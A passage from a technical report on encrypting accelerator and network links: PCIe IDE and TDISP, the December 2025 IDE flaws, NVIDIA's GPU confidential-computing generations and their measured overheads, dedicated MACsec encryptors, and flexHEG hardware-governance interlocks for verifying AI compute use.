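2. The platform's security manager authenticates the device with SPDM and sets up an IDE stream to it.
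3. It then sends a lock request. The device's security manager checks the configuration, freezes it, and replies with a random number. The lock request can also forbid firmware updates while the lock holds.
4. The virtual machine gets the device's certificate, its measurements and a report of how its interface is set up, including its memory ranges. It compares them with what it expects.
5. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the platform sends a start request that contains the random number from step 3. The device starts only if the number matches, which proves that nobody unlocked and relocked it after the check.
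6. The platform now lets the device read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. A bit in each IDE packet separates this trusted traffic from ordinary traffic.

If the hypervisor changes a frozen setting, for instance by moving the device's memory range, the device enters an error state in which it stops sending trusted traffic and protects the customer's data. The virtual machine then has to begin again from the unlocked state.

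All of this requires matching support in the processor, the device, any switches, the firmware and the operating systems, which can take a long time. For Linux, Williams posted his patches in December 2024, nearly two years after Solomon's article, and developers were still reviewing a fourth version of *PCI/IDE* in July 2025.

### The flaws of December 2025

On 9 December 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps companies handle security flaws, published *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), a note on three weaknesses in the standard itself. According to The Hacker News (2025), four Intel employees discovered them. Each flaw lets the receiver accept a stale or misplaced packet that should have failed a check, but none breaks AES-GCM.

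- **Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612).** The specification left out a check at the receiving port, so an attacker may be able to reorder traffic and make the receiver process old data. The counts of writes described above evidently did not catch every forbidden order.
- **Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613).** A device numbers its read requests so that it can match each reply to the right one. If a reply takes too long, the device gives up and may use the number again. An attacker who then delivers a packet with the matching number can make the device accept the wrong data as the answer to a newer request.
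- **Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614).** When the platform moves a device from one virtual machine to another, writes from the old owner may still be on their way. If nobody flushes the stream or changes its keys, those writes can land in the new owner's memory.

Official severity ratings for these flaws are modest. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* scores the reordering flaw at 1.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs local access and high privileges. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9614* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, scores the delayed-write flaw at 6.5. The scores use different versions of the scoring system, so they can't be compared directly. A low score for an attack that needs physical access is also less reassuring to a customer who bought IDE protection against the server's owner than to a company that owns its servers.

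PCI-SIG responded with an erratum to the specification and a draft change, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement". CERT/CC listed Intel and AMD products as affected and expected firmware and hardware updates. SecurityWeek's *Intel, AMD Processors Affected by PCIe Vulnerabilities* reported that major hardware vendors were investigating the impact. Firmware can probably fix the delayed-write flaw, since changing the keys whenever a device is reassigned would make old packets fail their checks. A check missing from the port's own circuits is harder to add later, which exposes IDE to the same risk as Cisco's CloudSec.

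### Hopper: encryption through bounce buffers

NVIDIA protected its bus traffic before IDE was ready. According to elsiejang1, the company began research on confidential computing for GPUs around 2019 at one customer's request. NVIDIA first offered the feature in July 2023 with its Hopper generation, starting with the H100, and declared it generally available in 2024.

Hopper uses no encryption in the PCIe ports. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data and exchange it through a bounce buffer, a region of shared memory that the hypervisor can also read.

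1. When the virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's driver inside it opens an SPDM session with the GPU's firmware and agrees on keys. Programs can run on the GPU only after it has passed attestation, the check of its signed measurements.
2. To send data, the driver encrypts it on the processor with AES-GCM and writes the ciphertext into the bounce buffer.
3. The GPU's copy engine, which has its own encryption circuits, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the data into protected GPU memory.

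For data going back, the GPU encrypts and the driver decrypts. The hypervisor and a bus analyzer both get ciphertext, and the method works with any PCIe switch. But the CPU has to copy and encrypt every byte, so in network-card terms, only the GPU end of the link has inline encryption.

Encryption had a larger gap for work that needs several GPUs. GPUs in one server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast link, through switch chips called NVSwitches. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic to the CPU but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. NVIDIA presents this as the way to get full eight-GPU performance.

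Other parts of Hopper's protection are also partial. According to elsiejang1, the H100 guards its memory with access controls but does not encrypt it, and some control messages and synchronisation data stay readable. The timing of transfers can also leak information.

### Blackwell: encrypted NVLink, and a dispute over TDISP

Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption circuits in NVLink. According to an answer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, these encrypt at close to the full speed of the link. Software support came after the chips. NVIDIA first told users in the thread to wait for a coming release, and one user later reported that encryption worked with a newer driver. Up to eight Blackwell GPUs can now share one protected virtual machine with encrypted NVLink between them.

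Accounts differ on whether Blackwell's B200 can use TDISP on its link to the processor. The B200's PCIe 5.0 connection does not rule it out, because the speed of a link is separate from the edition of the standard. The doubt arises because security notices commonly describe IDE as a feature introduced in PCIe 6.0. But PCI-SIG issued TDISP as a change notice that adds an optional feature to the base specification, and the CXL Consortium was presenting IDE for PCIe packets in September 2021, before PCI-SIG released version 6.0.

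Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the B100 and B200 can use TDISP and IDE in place of bounce buffers "in the future", given a compatible processor, firmware and driver. NVIDIA (2025) released the B200's confidential mode in August 2025 with a bounce buffer. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, still found software encryption on the bus and wrote that hardware and driver support for TDISP was not yet shipping on their system. So the B200 has the circuits for IDE, but servers that rely on them had not yet arrived. The December 2025 flaws did not affect GPUs in this confidential mode, because their traffic did not use IDE.

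Bounce buffers also keep network cards from accessing GPU memory directly. Normally a card can do this with RDMA, but in NVIDIA's confidential mode data has to go from the GPU through the processor to the card. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to restore the direct path if both the GPU and the card support it.

### What the encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on one server with eight B200s, with confidential mode on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably gains if the technology's overhead looks low, but they report high overheads as well as low ones.

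| Work on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, serving software as shipped | 34–39% less throughput |
| One GPU, serving software with patches | under 1% in most tests, 6.5% in the worst |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | 1.5% less throughput |
| Eight GPUs, same model, long answers | about 3% less throughput |
| Eight GPUs, same model, short answers | 14% less throughput |
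| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% more time |

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance, which agrees with the better rows.

The 34–39% loss comes from GPU idle time between steps. After each step, the serving software copies the newly generated words back to the CPU. Without encryption, the GPU starts the next step while this copy runs in the background. In confidential mode, the GPU waits until the copy finishes. A patch that moves the copy to a separate thread removes nearly all of the loss.

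Commands add more delay than data in this kind of work. Each time the processor launches work on the GPU, the command crosses an encrypted channel, which raises launch time from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. One common serving program makes about 185 launches per step, which adds over 2 milliseconds to each step. In a synthetic test with 181 separate launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long, but only 4% longer when the program bundled all the launches into one.

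Protection slows bulk data transfers over PCIe the most. The B200 received 51.6 GB/s from the processor without protection and about 10 GB/s with it. Elsewhere in the paper the protected figure is 3.5 GB/s, with no explanation for the difference. At these speeds, loading 100 GB of weights takes about 2 seconds without protection and between 10 and 29 seconds with it. Software encryption on the processor limits the speed, and a GPU's session uses only one core at a time. A single core could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, and adding threads didn't help. With 16 threads, the speed fell to 5.4 GB/s. Since the weights then stay in GPU memory, protection slows these transfers mainly when a server loads a model.

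Encrypting NVLink cut the bandwidth between GPUs by 11–18% in direct copies. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 10% for the group operations that AI models use, but their throughput figures give losses of 16% for one operation and 13% for the other. Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. These losses matter most where GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data, which is why training has an overhead of 10–13% and why one training run with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer. Software can reduce the traffic, but encrypting what remains still adds overhead.

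TDISP would remove the bounce buffer and the processor's share of the encryption work by encrypting in the PCIe port, but it would do nothing for NVLink.

### Rubin and what is in use in late 2026

Rubin, NVIDIA's current generation, extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 of its own Vera processors and the links between them. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus in the rack. PCIe matters less here because the processors and GPUs communicate over NVLink-C2C, another NVIDIA link. IDE and TDISP remain relevant to Rubin servers that use Intel or AMD processors.

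| NVIDIA generation | Link to the processor | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Software encryption through bounce buffers | Plaintext |
| Blackwell (B200) | Bounce buffers in use; circuits for IDE and TDISP present | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted, over NVLink-C2C | Encrypted, 72 GPUs |

NVIDIA says that it already builds more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or over 72,000 GPUs, and that Amazon and Google Cloud use them in production, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*.

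Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI developer run a protected model on a dedicated server in someone else's data centre without a virtual machine. It also extended confidential computing to its 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks and to 8-GPU Rubin servers. Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing, and Google Cloud has added it to a service built on Blackwell racks. NVIDIA says Apple will use its confidential computing on Google Cloud to expand Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple's AI requests.

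These announcements show that customers can turn on the encryption. NVIDIA has not published how many of its GPUs run with it on, and a company that trains on its own servers has less reason to accept a 10–13% slowdown.

NVIDIA's rivals were behind at the start of 2026, when elsiejang1 surveyed their public documents:

- **AMD Instinct** GPUs can connect to a protected virtual machine through an extension of AMD's processors that uses TDISP. This encrypts the link between processor and GPU, but the GPU has no protected environment of its own. A white paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs treats this kind of arrangement as a fallback that may leak through side channels, such as timing.
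- **Google's TPUs** did not support confidential computing, as a Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025. More demand might get it onto Google's plans, the representative added.
- **Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia** chips had no equivalent either. Amazon's Nitro cards isolate the servers around them, and Amazon offers full GPU protection to customers who rent NVIDIA chips.

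The survey mainly covered protected execution on the chip, so it is weaker evidence about links alone. It lists no encrypted link for the TPU, Trainium or Inferentia, but Google and Amazon could have added one without advertising it, and newer chips may differ. If a developer runs one model on several makes of accelerator, as Anthropic does, the model is only as well protected as it is on the weakest of them.

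### No separate box for PCIe

Telephone lines and Ethernet had standalone encryptors for years or decades before encryption moved into other equipment. PCIe seems to have had none. Its traffic went from plaintext to software encryption on the processor, and then to encryption by circuits in the port.

Space and speed would have made a separate encryptor awkward for PCIe. A PCIe connection inside a server is usually a few centimetres of circuit board, and with an encryptor at each end, an analyzer could still connect to the exposed wiring between each encryptor and its chip. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries about 500 Gb/s in each direction, over twice what Rohde & Schwarz's fastest separate network encryptors handle.

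Who the attacker was mattered more. A company that put a KG-84 on a telephone line owned the box and used it to keep out people outside the building. A customer who rents a GPU needs protection from the data center's operator, who would also install and maintain any external box. Only the processor and GPU can hold keys that the operator can't reach, so the encryption has to start and end inside them.

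Suppliers therefore sell IDE as part of a chip. Synopsys licenses an encryption module that attaches to its PCIe 6.x controller, and a chip designer builds both into the same piece of silicon. The separate devices engineers put into PCIe links are bus analyzers. Once IDE is on, an analyzer without the keys records only headers and ciphertext.

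## Why encryption moved into the chips, and where separate boxes remain

There seem to have been no separate boxes for PCIe encryption before it was built into chips. Network cards mostly took over encryption that processors had been doing in software. Only MACsec, built into transceivers, switch chips and optical modules, did a job that companies had been buying separate boxes to do. So the move into chips probably had no single cause, and the reasons for MACsec's move may have little to do with GPUs.

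### Speed, cost and power

Encryption began moving into chips while separate boxes could still match their speed, so faster links don't explain the start of the move. Marvell's first MACsec PHY, in 2008, ran at 1 Gb/s. Thales and SafeNet had been selling 1 Gb/s boxes for two years, and Thales already had one for 10 Gb/s. The box makers kept up for a while. ViaSat launched a 100 Gb/s box in August 2016, according to C4ISRNET's *Viasat unveils high speed encryptor* (2016).

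Chips were already replacing separate encryption boxes before a speed gap opened between them and higher speeds made boxes harder to build. General Dynamics' *GD Mission Systems Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet Encryptor* (2022) announced a contract to develop a 400 Gb/s box, three years after Broadcom had a PHY for two ports of that speed. In 2026, Ciena and Toshiba sent encrypted data at 1.6 Tb/s between Chicago and Hammond, Indiana, with the encryption inside the optical transceivers, according to Telecompaper's *Ciena, Toshiba deploy quantum-safe encryption on US Midwest link*. That is twice what General Dynamics' fastest box carries in one direction.

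Cost per port fits the dates better. At SafeNet's 2006 list price, a 1 Gb/s box on every port of a 48-port switch would have cost $2.4 million, before the boxes at the far ends. By April 2010 Marvell had shipped more than a million MACsec ports, which at the same price would have come to $50 billion. Nobody was going to spend that, so chips mainly brought encryption to cables that would never have had any. (Many of those ports may never have had encryption switched on.)

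Building MACsec into a switch or router saves money because it shares the device's case, power supply and management software, not because MACsec itself is especially cheap. Senetas, an Australian encryptor maker, concedes in *High-Assurance WAN Encryption vs Multi-Purpose Devices* that this is the low-cost option, but finds "little or no cost advantage" when MACsec runs in a dedicated box.

Saving power mattered mostly at a later step, when Broadcom moved MACsec from separate PHYs into the routing chip, which saved perhaps 200 watts per line card.

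The latency added by separate encryption boxes mattered little between buildings, because even a pair of slow Ethernet encryptors added no more delay than a few kilometres of fibre. It would be decisive inside a server, where a small write from one B200 GPU to another takes 3.7 microseconds without encryption. Two boxes that each added one microsecond would lengthen that write by more than half.

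### Standards, and how long chips took to follow

A common standard lets a chip company sell encryption to equipment makers whose products must work together. The IEEE approved MACsec on 8 June 2006, according to IEEE 802.1's *802.1AE-2006*. The table lists that date and others alongside early chips at each stage. Some of these chips may not have been the first, so the lags are approximate.

| Stage | Standard | Early chip | Lag |
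|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec in Ethernet PHYs | 2006 | Marvell's PHY, 2008 | 2 years |
| MACsec on every port of a routing chip sold to equipment makers | 2006 | Broadcom's Jericho2c+, 2020 | 14 years |
| MACsec in long-distance optical modules | 2006 | Marvell's Electra and Libra, announced 2026 | 20 years |
| TLS in network cards | 1999 | Chelsio's T6, 2016 | 17 years |
| PSP in network cards | Published 2022 | Cards already in Google's servers | None |
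| PCIe IDE in GPUs | By September 2021 | NVIDIA's B200, on sale by 2025 | About 4 years |

The lags in the three MACsec rows range from 2 to 20 years, so something other than the standards determined when each chip became worth making. For the routing chip, Broadcom cited the power that separate parts used at 400 Gb/s. The lag for TLS was 17 years, partly because TCP makes TLS awkward to process on a card.

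Google went ahead without a standard, as NVIDIA did when it added encryption to NVLink. Each company controlled the equipment at both ends of the link. The makers of separate boxes had also controlled both ends, since customers bought encryptors in matched pairs. A standard seems necessary only when different companies make the two ends, as is normal for an Ethernet cable or a PCIe slot.

Hardware encryption over PCIe also takes more than a chip with the right circuits. Asad and Grunseid's B200 server was still encrypting in software in June 2026, almost five years after the CXL Consortium presented IDE.

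### Keys at the endpoint, attackers inside the server

Google wanted a separate key for each connection. An encryption box on the line can identify the cable it sits on, but the software that opened each connection would have had to notify the box. The network card already exchanges messages with that software. The case for building encryption into the chip is stronger for GPUs, because the customer's virtual machine needs proof that the GPU is genuine, and only the GPU can provide it.

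Between two routers this hardly matters. An administrator can enter the same long-term key into two routers as easily as into two boxes.

The best explanation for encryption on accelerator links is that the assumed attacker changed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, concludes that a secure channel has to run from one chip to the other. The same reasoning then extended to the links between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that H100 customers had to route secure traffic between GPUs through the host processor. Blackwell removed that need by adding encrypted NVLink.

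But concern about attackers inside the server played no part in Marvell's 2008 PHY. Broadcom's customers in 2020 wanted to encrypt links that left their premises, the same concern that led customers to buy the KG-84.

Cost per port best explains why MACsec moved into the chips. For network cards the best explanation is processor time, and for accelerators it is untrusted server operators. Speed, power and standards affected when each change came and what form it took.

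### How many boxes one GPU would need

An H100 has about 900 GB/s (7,200 Gb/s) of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions. By comparison, Viasat advertises its KG-142 encryption box at up to 200 Gb/s. Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* shows that this figure also counts both directions, so the box carries up to 100 Gb/s each way.

900 GB/s × 8 bits = 7,200 Gb/s

7,200 ÷ 200 = 36 boxes

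Anyone who took the 200 Gb/s to mean each direction would get 18, which is wrong by half.

The estimate assumes that every link runs at full rate in both directions at once, that encryption adds no bytes, and that there are no spares. If encryption added 10% to the traffic, the count would be 40. The estimate also assumes that the boxes can process NVLink, but they only handle Ethernet. NVIDIA divides the H100's bandwidth into 18 links of 200 Gb/s each way, so two boxes would have to share each link.

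Each GPU needs 36 boxes, so a server with eight GPUs needs 288, provided the boxes leave the addresses readable so that the NVSwitch chips can forward the traffic. If the boxes encrypt the addresses too, each link also needs boxes at the switch end, which brings the total to 576.

Each KG-142 takes up one rack unit and weighs 28 pounds (12.7 kg), according to Defense Advancement's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor*. The 288 boxes for a single server would fill almost seven full-height racks and weigh about 3.7 tonnes.

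Faster boxes greatly reduce the number needed. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions (100Gb-1.6Tb)* lists a one-unit box that carries up to 800 Gb/s each way with two encryption modules fitted. Five of these would serve one H100, and 40 would serve the whole server. That number is no longer absurd, but the encryptors would still fill almost a rack per server.

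The harder problem is where to put the box. In an eight-GPU H100 server, NVLink runs across a circuit board, so there is no cable where a box could be inserted. Even with a cable, the wiring between the GPU and the box would be as exposed as with PCIe. The encryption circuits in Blackwell's ports avoid both problems but reduce bandwidth somewhat.

### A MACsec standard for separate boxes

Interest in separate Ethernet encryptors continued after MACsec became common in PHYs. In June 2014, the IEEE group responsible for MACsec asked for permission to write a standard for them. The request, IEEE 802.1's *P802.1AEcg* (2014), listed about 12 expected active participants and gave March 2016 as the expected completion date. The amendment came out in 2017, eleven years after the original MACsec standard.

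IEEE 802.1's *802.1AEcg-2017* standardised a bump-in-the-wire encryptor called an Ethernet Data Encryption device (EDE), a bridge with one port towards the customer's network and one towards the carrier's. It describes EDEs as separate systems "dedicated to that purpose and having minimal additional functionality".

Ordinary MACsec works badly across a carrier's network, for three reasons that the amendment deals with.

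- MACsec encrypts the VLAN tag, but carriers often use the VLAN number to decide which service a frame belongs to. An EDE protects the traffic while still letting the carrier make that choice.
- Key agreement messages go by default to an address that carrier switches treat as their own, so the switches may absorb the messages and the two ends never agree on a key. The amendment uses new addresses for communication between EDEs.
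- A carrier may deliver urgent frames ahead of others, and strict replay protection then discards the frames that arrive late. An EDE can keep a separate packet count for each priority. The encryptors of the 2000s had no good answer to this.

The demand came largely from NSA. The project's justification, IEEE 802's *Criteria for Standards Development (CSD) for a proposed PAR*, promises "multiple vendors and numerous users", but the only requirements it names are those NSA identified while writing its own Ethernet Security Specification.

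NSA was also the customer for the products. Viasat launched the KG-142 to meet the agency's specification, and ViaSat (2017) announced in March 2017 that NSA had certified it as a Type 1 device, which may protect classified information. It runs MACsec with AES-GCM and 256-bit keys, much like a switch port. An additional mode hides the headers of the protected network, which ordinary MACsec leaves readable. Viasat promises that a software upgrade can bring the box up to a newer government specification without hardware changes.

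In October 2023 General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023) reported NSA certification for another model, a rugged 10 Gb/s box. NSA had said in 1984 that it wanted security built into products from the start, but it was still paying companies to develop separate boxes nearly four decades later, when it directly awarded the 400 Gb/s contract of 2022.

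### The dispute over dedicated encryptors

In the white paper quoted above, Senetas, which sells dedicated encryptors, argues for separate boxes over MACsec in switches and routers. The boxes get the better mark in nearly every row of the paper's comparison table. Some of its arguments are stronger than others.

The best argument for separate boxes is that their flaws are easier to repair. Senetas builds its encryptors around FPGAs, which it can reconfigure after sale, while MACsec in a switch usually runs in fixed circuits. Cisco's failure to fix the CloudSec flaw supports this argument.

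Separating encryption from routing is also an advantage. A router needs frequent software patches, and if it also encrypts, each patch can interrupt encryption or introduce a fault near the keys. A box that only encrypts needs fewer patches, and its owner can patch the router without touching the box. Senetas adds that its boxes have tamper-resistant cases, which switches and routers lack, and that dedicated boxes commonly hold more certifications, at higher levels.

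Its objection that MACsec decrypts at every hop is much weaker. Senetas admits in the paper that on a point-to-point link over a customer's own fibre, MACsec does the same job as on a local network, because there are no hops in between. Senetas is right about carrier networks, but the EDE amendment was written to address that problem, and Senetas says only that it leaves some limitations and "has not been adopted widely".

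The makers of integrated chips don't seem to have answered Senetas by name. Cisco, Arista and Marvell argue for their own products on cost, capacity and convenience, which is an indirect reply, but they don't address separate certification. Customers who need that certification will not care much about saving rack space.

Separate boxes and built-in encryption do compete directly on protection against quantum computers, which could eventually break the public-key algorithms that devices use to agree on keys and check signatures. Senetas' table marks MACsec in switches as not ready for quantum-safe cryptography, but that is out of date as a general claim. *From Strategy to Architecture* (Chisholm, 2026) describes Cisco's plans for quantum-safe protection in its communications, its chips and the firmware that loads before the operating system, and the Chicago pilot used quantum-safe algorithms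 in a transceiver.

The AES circuits in a MACsec port can mostly stay, since quantum computers threaten 256-bit AES far less than public-key cryptography. The login that produces the long-term key, which is usually software, has to change, and so does the check on the device's own firmware, which may rely on a key fixed in the chip. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, NSA warned in an advisory of 2 December 2026 that firmware signatures and the hardware behind them may be impossible to update after purchase, so owners should plan to replace equipment where necessary.

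The replacement algorithms may themselves need replacing. Days before the advisory, Anthropic disclosed a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standard algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it does not break them in practice. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the advisory treats the ability to replace an algorithm as just as important as the algorithm's strength. That favours equipment that can change its cryptography through a software update, which includes good boxes and some switches.

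### Growing or shrinking?

Few public figures exist for this market as a whole, because most encryptor makers are divisions of much larger companies. Senetas is small and publishes audited accounts, so it is a useful but narrow gauge.

| Year to June | Revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A$21.6 million | |
| 2025 | A$19.3 million | −11% |
| 2026 | A$20.2 million | +5% |

The 2024 figure comes from *Senetas Corporation Limited (ASX:SEN)* (2026), by the data service Stock Analysis. In 2025 the company blamed "temporary headwinds in product sales", and ShareCafe's *Senetas (ASX:SEN) Full-Year 2025 Results* reported that maintenance made up more than half of revenue, which suggests the company relied largely on boxes it had already sold.

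The latest accounts, Senetas' *Appendix 4E* (2026), look healthier. Product sales rose 22%, and revenue would have grown 9.3% without the stronger Australian dollar. But Thales, which distributes the boxes worldwide, was building up its stock, so some of the products sold had not yet reached users. The extra stock may be a sign of strong future demand, as Senetas believes.

The company is still small. According to Senetas' *Race to become quantum safe*, it had 32 employees in June 2026, and its largest transaction was a government contract in South America worth about US$1.7 million. It is developing new 10 and 100 Gb/s encryptors, so it expects people to keep buying them. But its CN9000 already runs at 100 Gb/s, and the new models don't appear to be designed for the speeds used in large data centres.

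The NSA advisory may bring more orders. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. On 4 December Senetas told the Australian stock exchange that its encryptors already support the new standards and that customers can update installed units by software. Its shares rose as much as 41% that day, according to a German stock-market site's report, *Senetas Aktie springt zweistellig* (2026). The company announced no new orders, and formal certification is still pending. If existing boxes need only a software update, Senetas may sell fewer new ones than investors hope.

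On this evidence, the market for separate encryption boxes is roughly flat, but their share of all encrypted traffic is almost certainly falling, because a single Jericho4 port carries eight times as much as Senetas' fastest box.

### Where a separate box survives

Separate boxes remain in use where the buyer does not trust the maker of the network equipment. A government that puts a KG-142 on each side of a commercial network needs to trust only those two boxes. Some buyers also want their own cipher. Senetas reports demand for products with country-specific encryption algorithms and calls this a gap in the market. Chip makers have little reason to fill it, since a MACsec chip has to run the cipher that everyone else runs. IEEE 802 defended mandatory ciphers as necessary for equipment from different makers to work together when it answered a comment on the EDE amendment during its adoption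 as an international standard.

A separate box only works if the buyer controls the building it sits in, and a customer who rents a GPU does not. Encryption has therefore stayed in separate boxes for buyers who distrust the vendor and moved into chips for customers who distrust the operator.

A need to inspect the encryption separately also helps keep it in its own box, though inspection is a continuing expense. Senetas expects to spend A$1.0–1.5 million more on research and development next year, partly to renew and upgrade certifications, which is a lot for a company of its size. The separation tends to disappear when no outside party requires it. Microsoft, for example, owned everything on both sides of its Catapult FPGA and later put the FPGA on the same board as the network chip.

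Old equipment that its owner can't change is the weakest of the three conditions, because plug-in modules now meet part of the need. *Protect Your Industrial Network Without a Redesign* (Nass, 2026) describes Pantherun's Blaze, an encrypting transceiver for links of 1 or 10 Gb/s. It is meant for railways, traffic systems and factories, where equipment stays in service for a long time and replacing switches just to add encryption may be impractical. Two modules, one at each end of a fibre, replace a pair of boxes and leave no extra appliance to manage. But the module needs a standard transceiver socket, which also powers it, so a machine with only a serial port or a fixed copper connector still needs a box.

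## Controls placed on accelerator links, and what they can see once the link is encrypted

The buyer of a separate encryption box usually controls the buildings at both ends of the line, but a regulator or rival state that wants to know how a company uses its accelerators controls neither the company's buildings nor its chips. Several groups have therefore proposed external controls, devices on or beside an accelerator's links that record or restrict what passes through.

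*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how states that compete over AI could use external controls. Each state hesitates to restrict its own companies without good evidence that its rivals are doing the same. Inspectors with full access to the data centres could supply that evidence, but they would also learn how the models work, and no third party has the trust of every major power. With an external control, the party that runs the accelerators (the operator) could prove one narrow claim to an outside party (the verifier) and keep everything else private. The claim might be that no model in the data centre took more than an agreed amount of computation to train.

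Encryption affects the proposals very differently because some require reading all of the traffic, while others require only measuring its volume.

### The interlock and the guarantee processor

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a design commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. It seals a small additional processor in one enclosure with an accelerator or a group of accelerators. This guarantee processor checks whether the accelerator's work follows agreed rules and signs a certificate that the operator can show to the verifier, while the data stays inside the enclosure. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors cause the secret keys to be erased, and some versions would also disable the accelerator permanently.

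In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want outsiders to be able to audit the guarantee processor. This is more realistic than auditing a GPU because the guarantee processor is simpler and its maker can publish the design without revealing trade secrets.

The guarantee processor also needs reliable information about what the accelerator is doing. Reports from the accelerator's own software are little use to a verifier who distrusts that software. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass into or out of the accelerator. The guarantee processor can use it to read and stop this traffic, so the design can enforce rules as well as check whether they are followed. The verifier doesn't have to understand how the accelerator works internally, which makes the design easier to adapt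 to new chips.

One example rule limits the total arithmetic in a training run. Each accelerator in a large run seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so the guarantee processors need information about how data moves between accelerators to determine what the whole group is computing. They might also repeat a sample of the work. Rechecking one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell GPU would take about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power.

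The interlock could be a block inside the accelerator chip, a small chip beside it, part of its memory, or a separate relay or switch on the network. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB/s with its memory, up to 900 GB/s with other GPUs over NVLink, and up to 128 GB/s over PCIe. An interlock farther from the chip therefore has less traffic to handle but also less data to inspect.

A replacement network card is probably the quickest version to deploy, since an operator can fit one to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. A server's network card already handles everything the server sends to other servers, and it can read GPU memory directly. Amazon's Nitro cards set a precedent for using the card as a security boundary. But cloud companies have built their own network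 protocols and hardware, which would be expensive to replace.

Less traffic also passes through the card than the word "interlock" suggests. Current cards carry up to 100 GB/s and sit on the path to other servers. GPUs inside one server exchange data over NVLink without going through the card.

### What it costs an interlock to encrypt

In the full design, the interlock encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power this takes on an H100. AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The authentication tag adds half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

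share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Interface of the H100 | Traffic | Share of computing power to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

The printed calculation for PCIe uses the memory's 3,000 GB/s by mistake. The correct figure of 128 GB/s gives the 0.5% that Petrie and Aarne state.

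The estimate is rough because it assumes the GPU's arithmetic units run AES, and dedicated circuits would be more efficient, but it seems to have the right order of magnitude. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 3.4% for NVLink is about 24 watts. At the 11 watts estimated earlier for a MACsec PHY with two 400 Gb/s ports, the same traffic would take about 50 watts, though a PHY does more than encrypt. Either power draw would be more practical than 36 KG-142 boxes for each GPU.

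If the interlock can't keep up with the traffic, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating only a pseudorandom part of it. A simpler interlock could also read the data from a buffer and leave the encryption to other hardware.

### Keys as a means of control

An interlock that encrypts also decides who can decrypt. Petrie and Aarne describe how a group of accelerators would start work:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
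2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the receivers for its own accelerator.
3. It looks up the receivers' public keys, either in a local table or from an outside governance system that can approve or refuse the request.
4. It generates a random AES-GCM key and loads it into its encryption circuits.
5. It encrypts that key with each approved receiver's public key and sends it to them.
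6. The receivers recover the key and load it into their own circuits to decrypt what arrives.

If the governance system handles step 3, it gets the layout of every cluster before work starts, without reading any of the data. It can also attach limits on bandwidth or time to its approval. An accelerator that isn't on the list receives only ciphertext, so the list is one way to hold a training run to an agreed number of chips.

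Each sender uses a single key for all its receivers because accelerators often send the same data to many others. No two senders share a key, so they can't accidentally use the same nonce with the same key. But every receiver holds the sender's key, so the group has the same weakness as a MACsec group with a shared key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past traffic with a private key that only it holds.

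Some network switches add up numbers from many accelerators as the data passes through. This encryption would prevent that unless the switches became flexHEG devices with their own keys.

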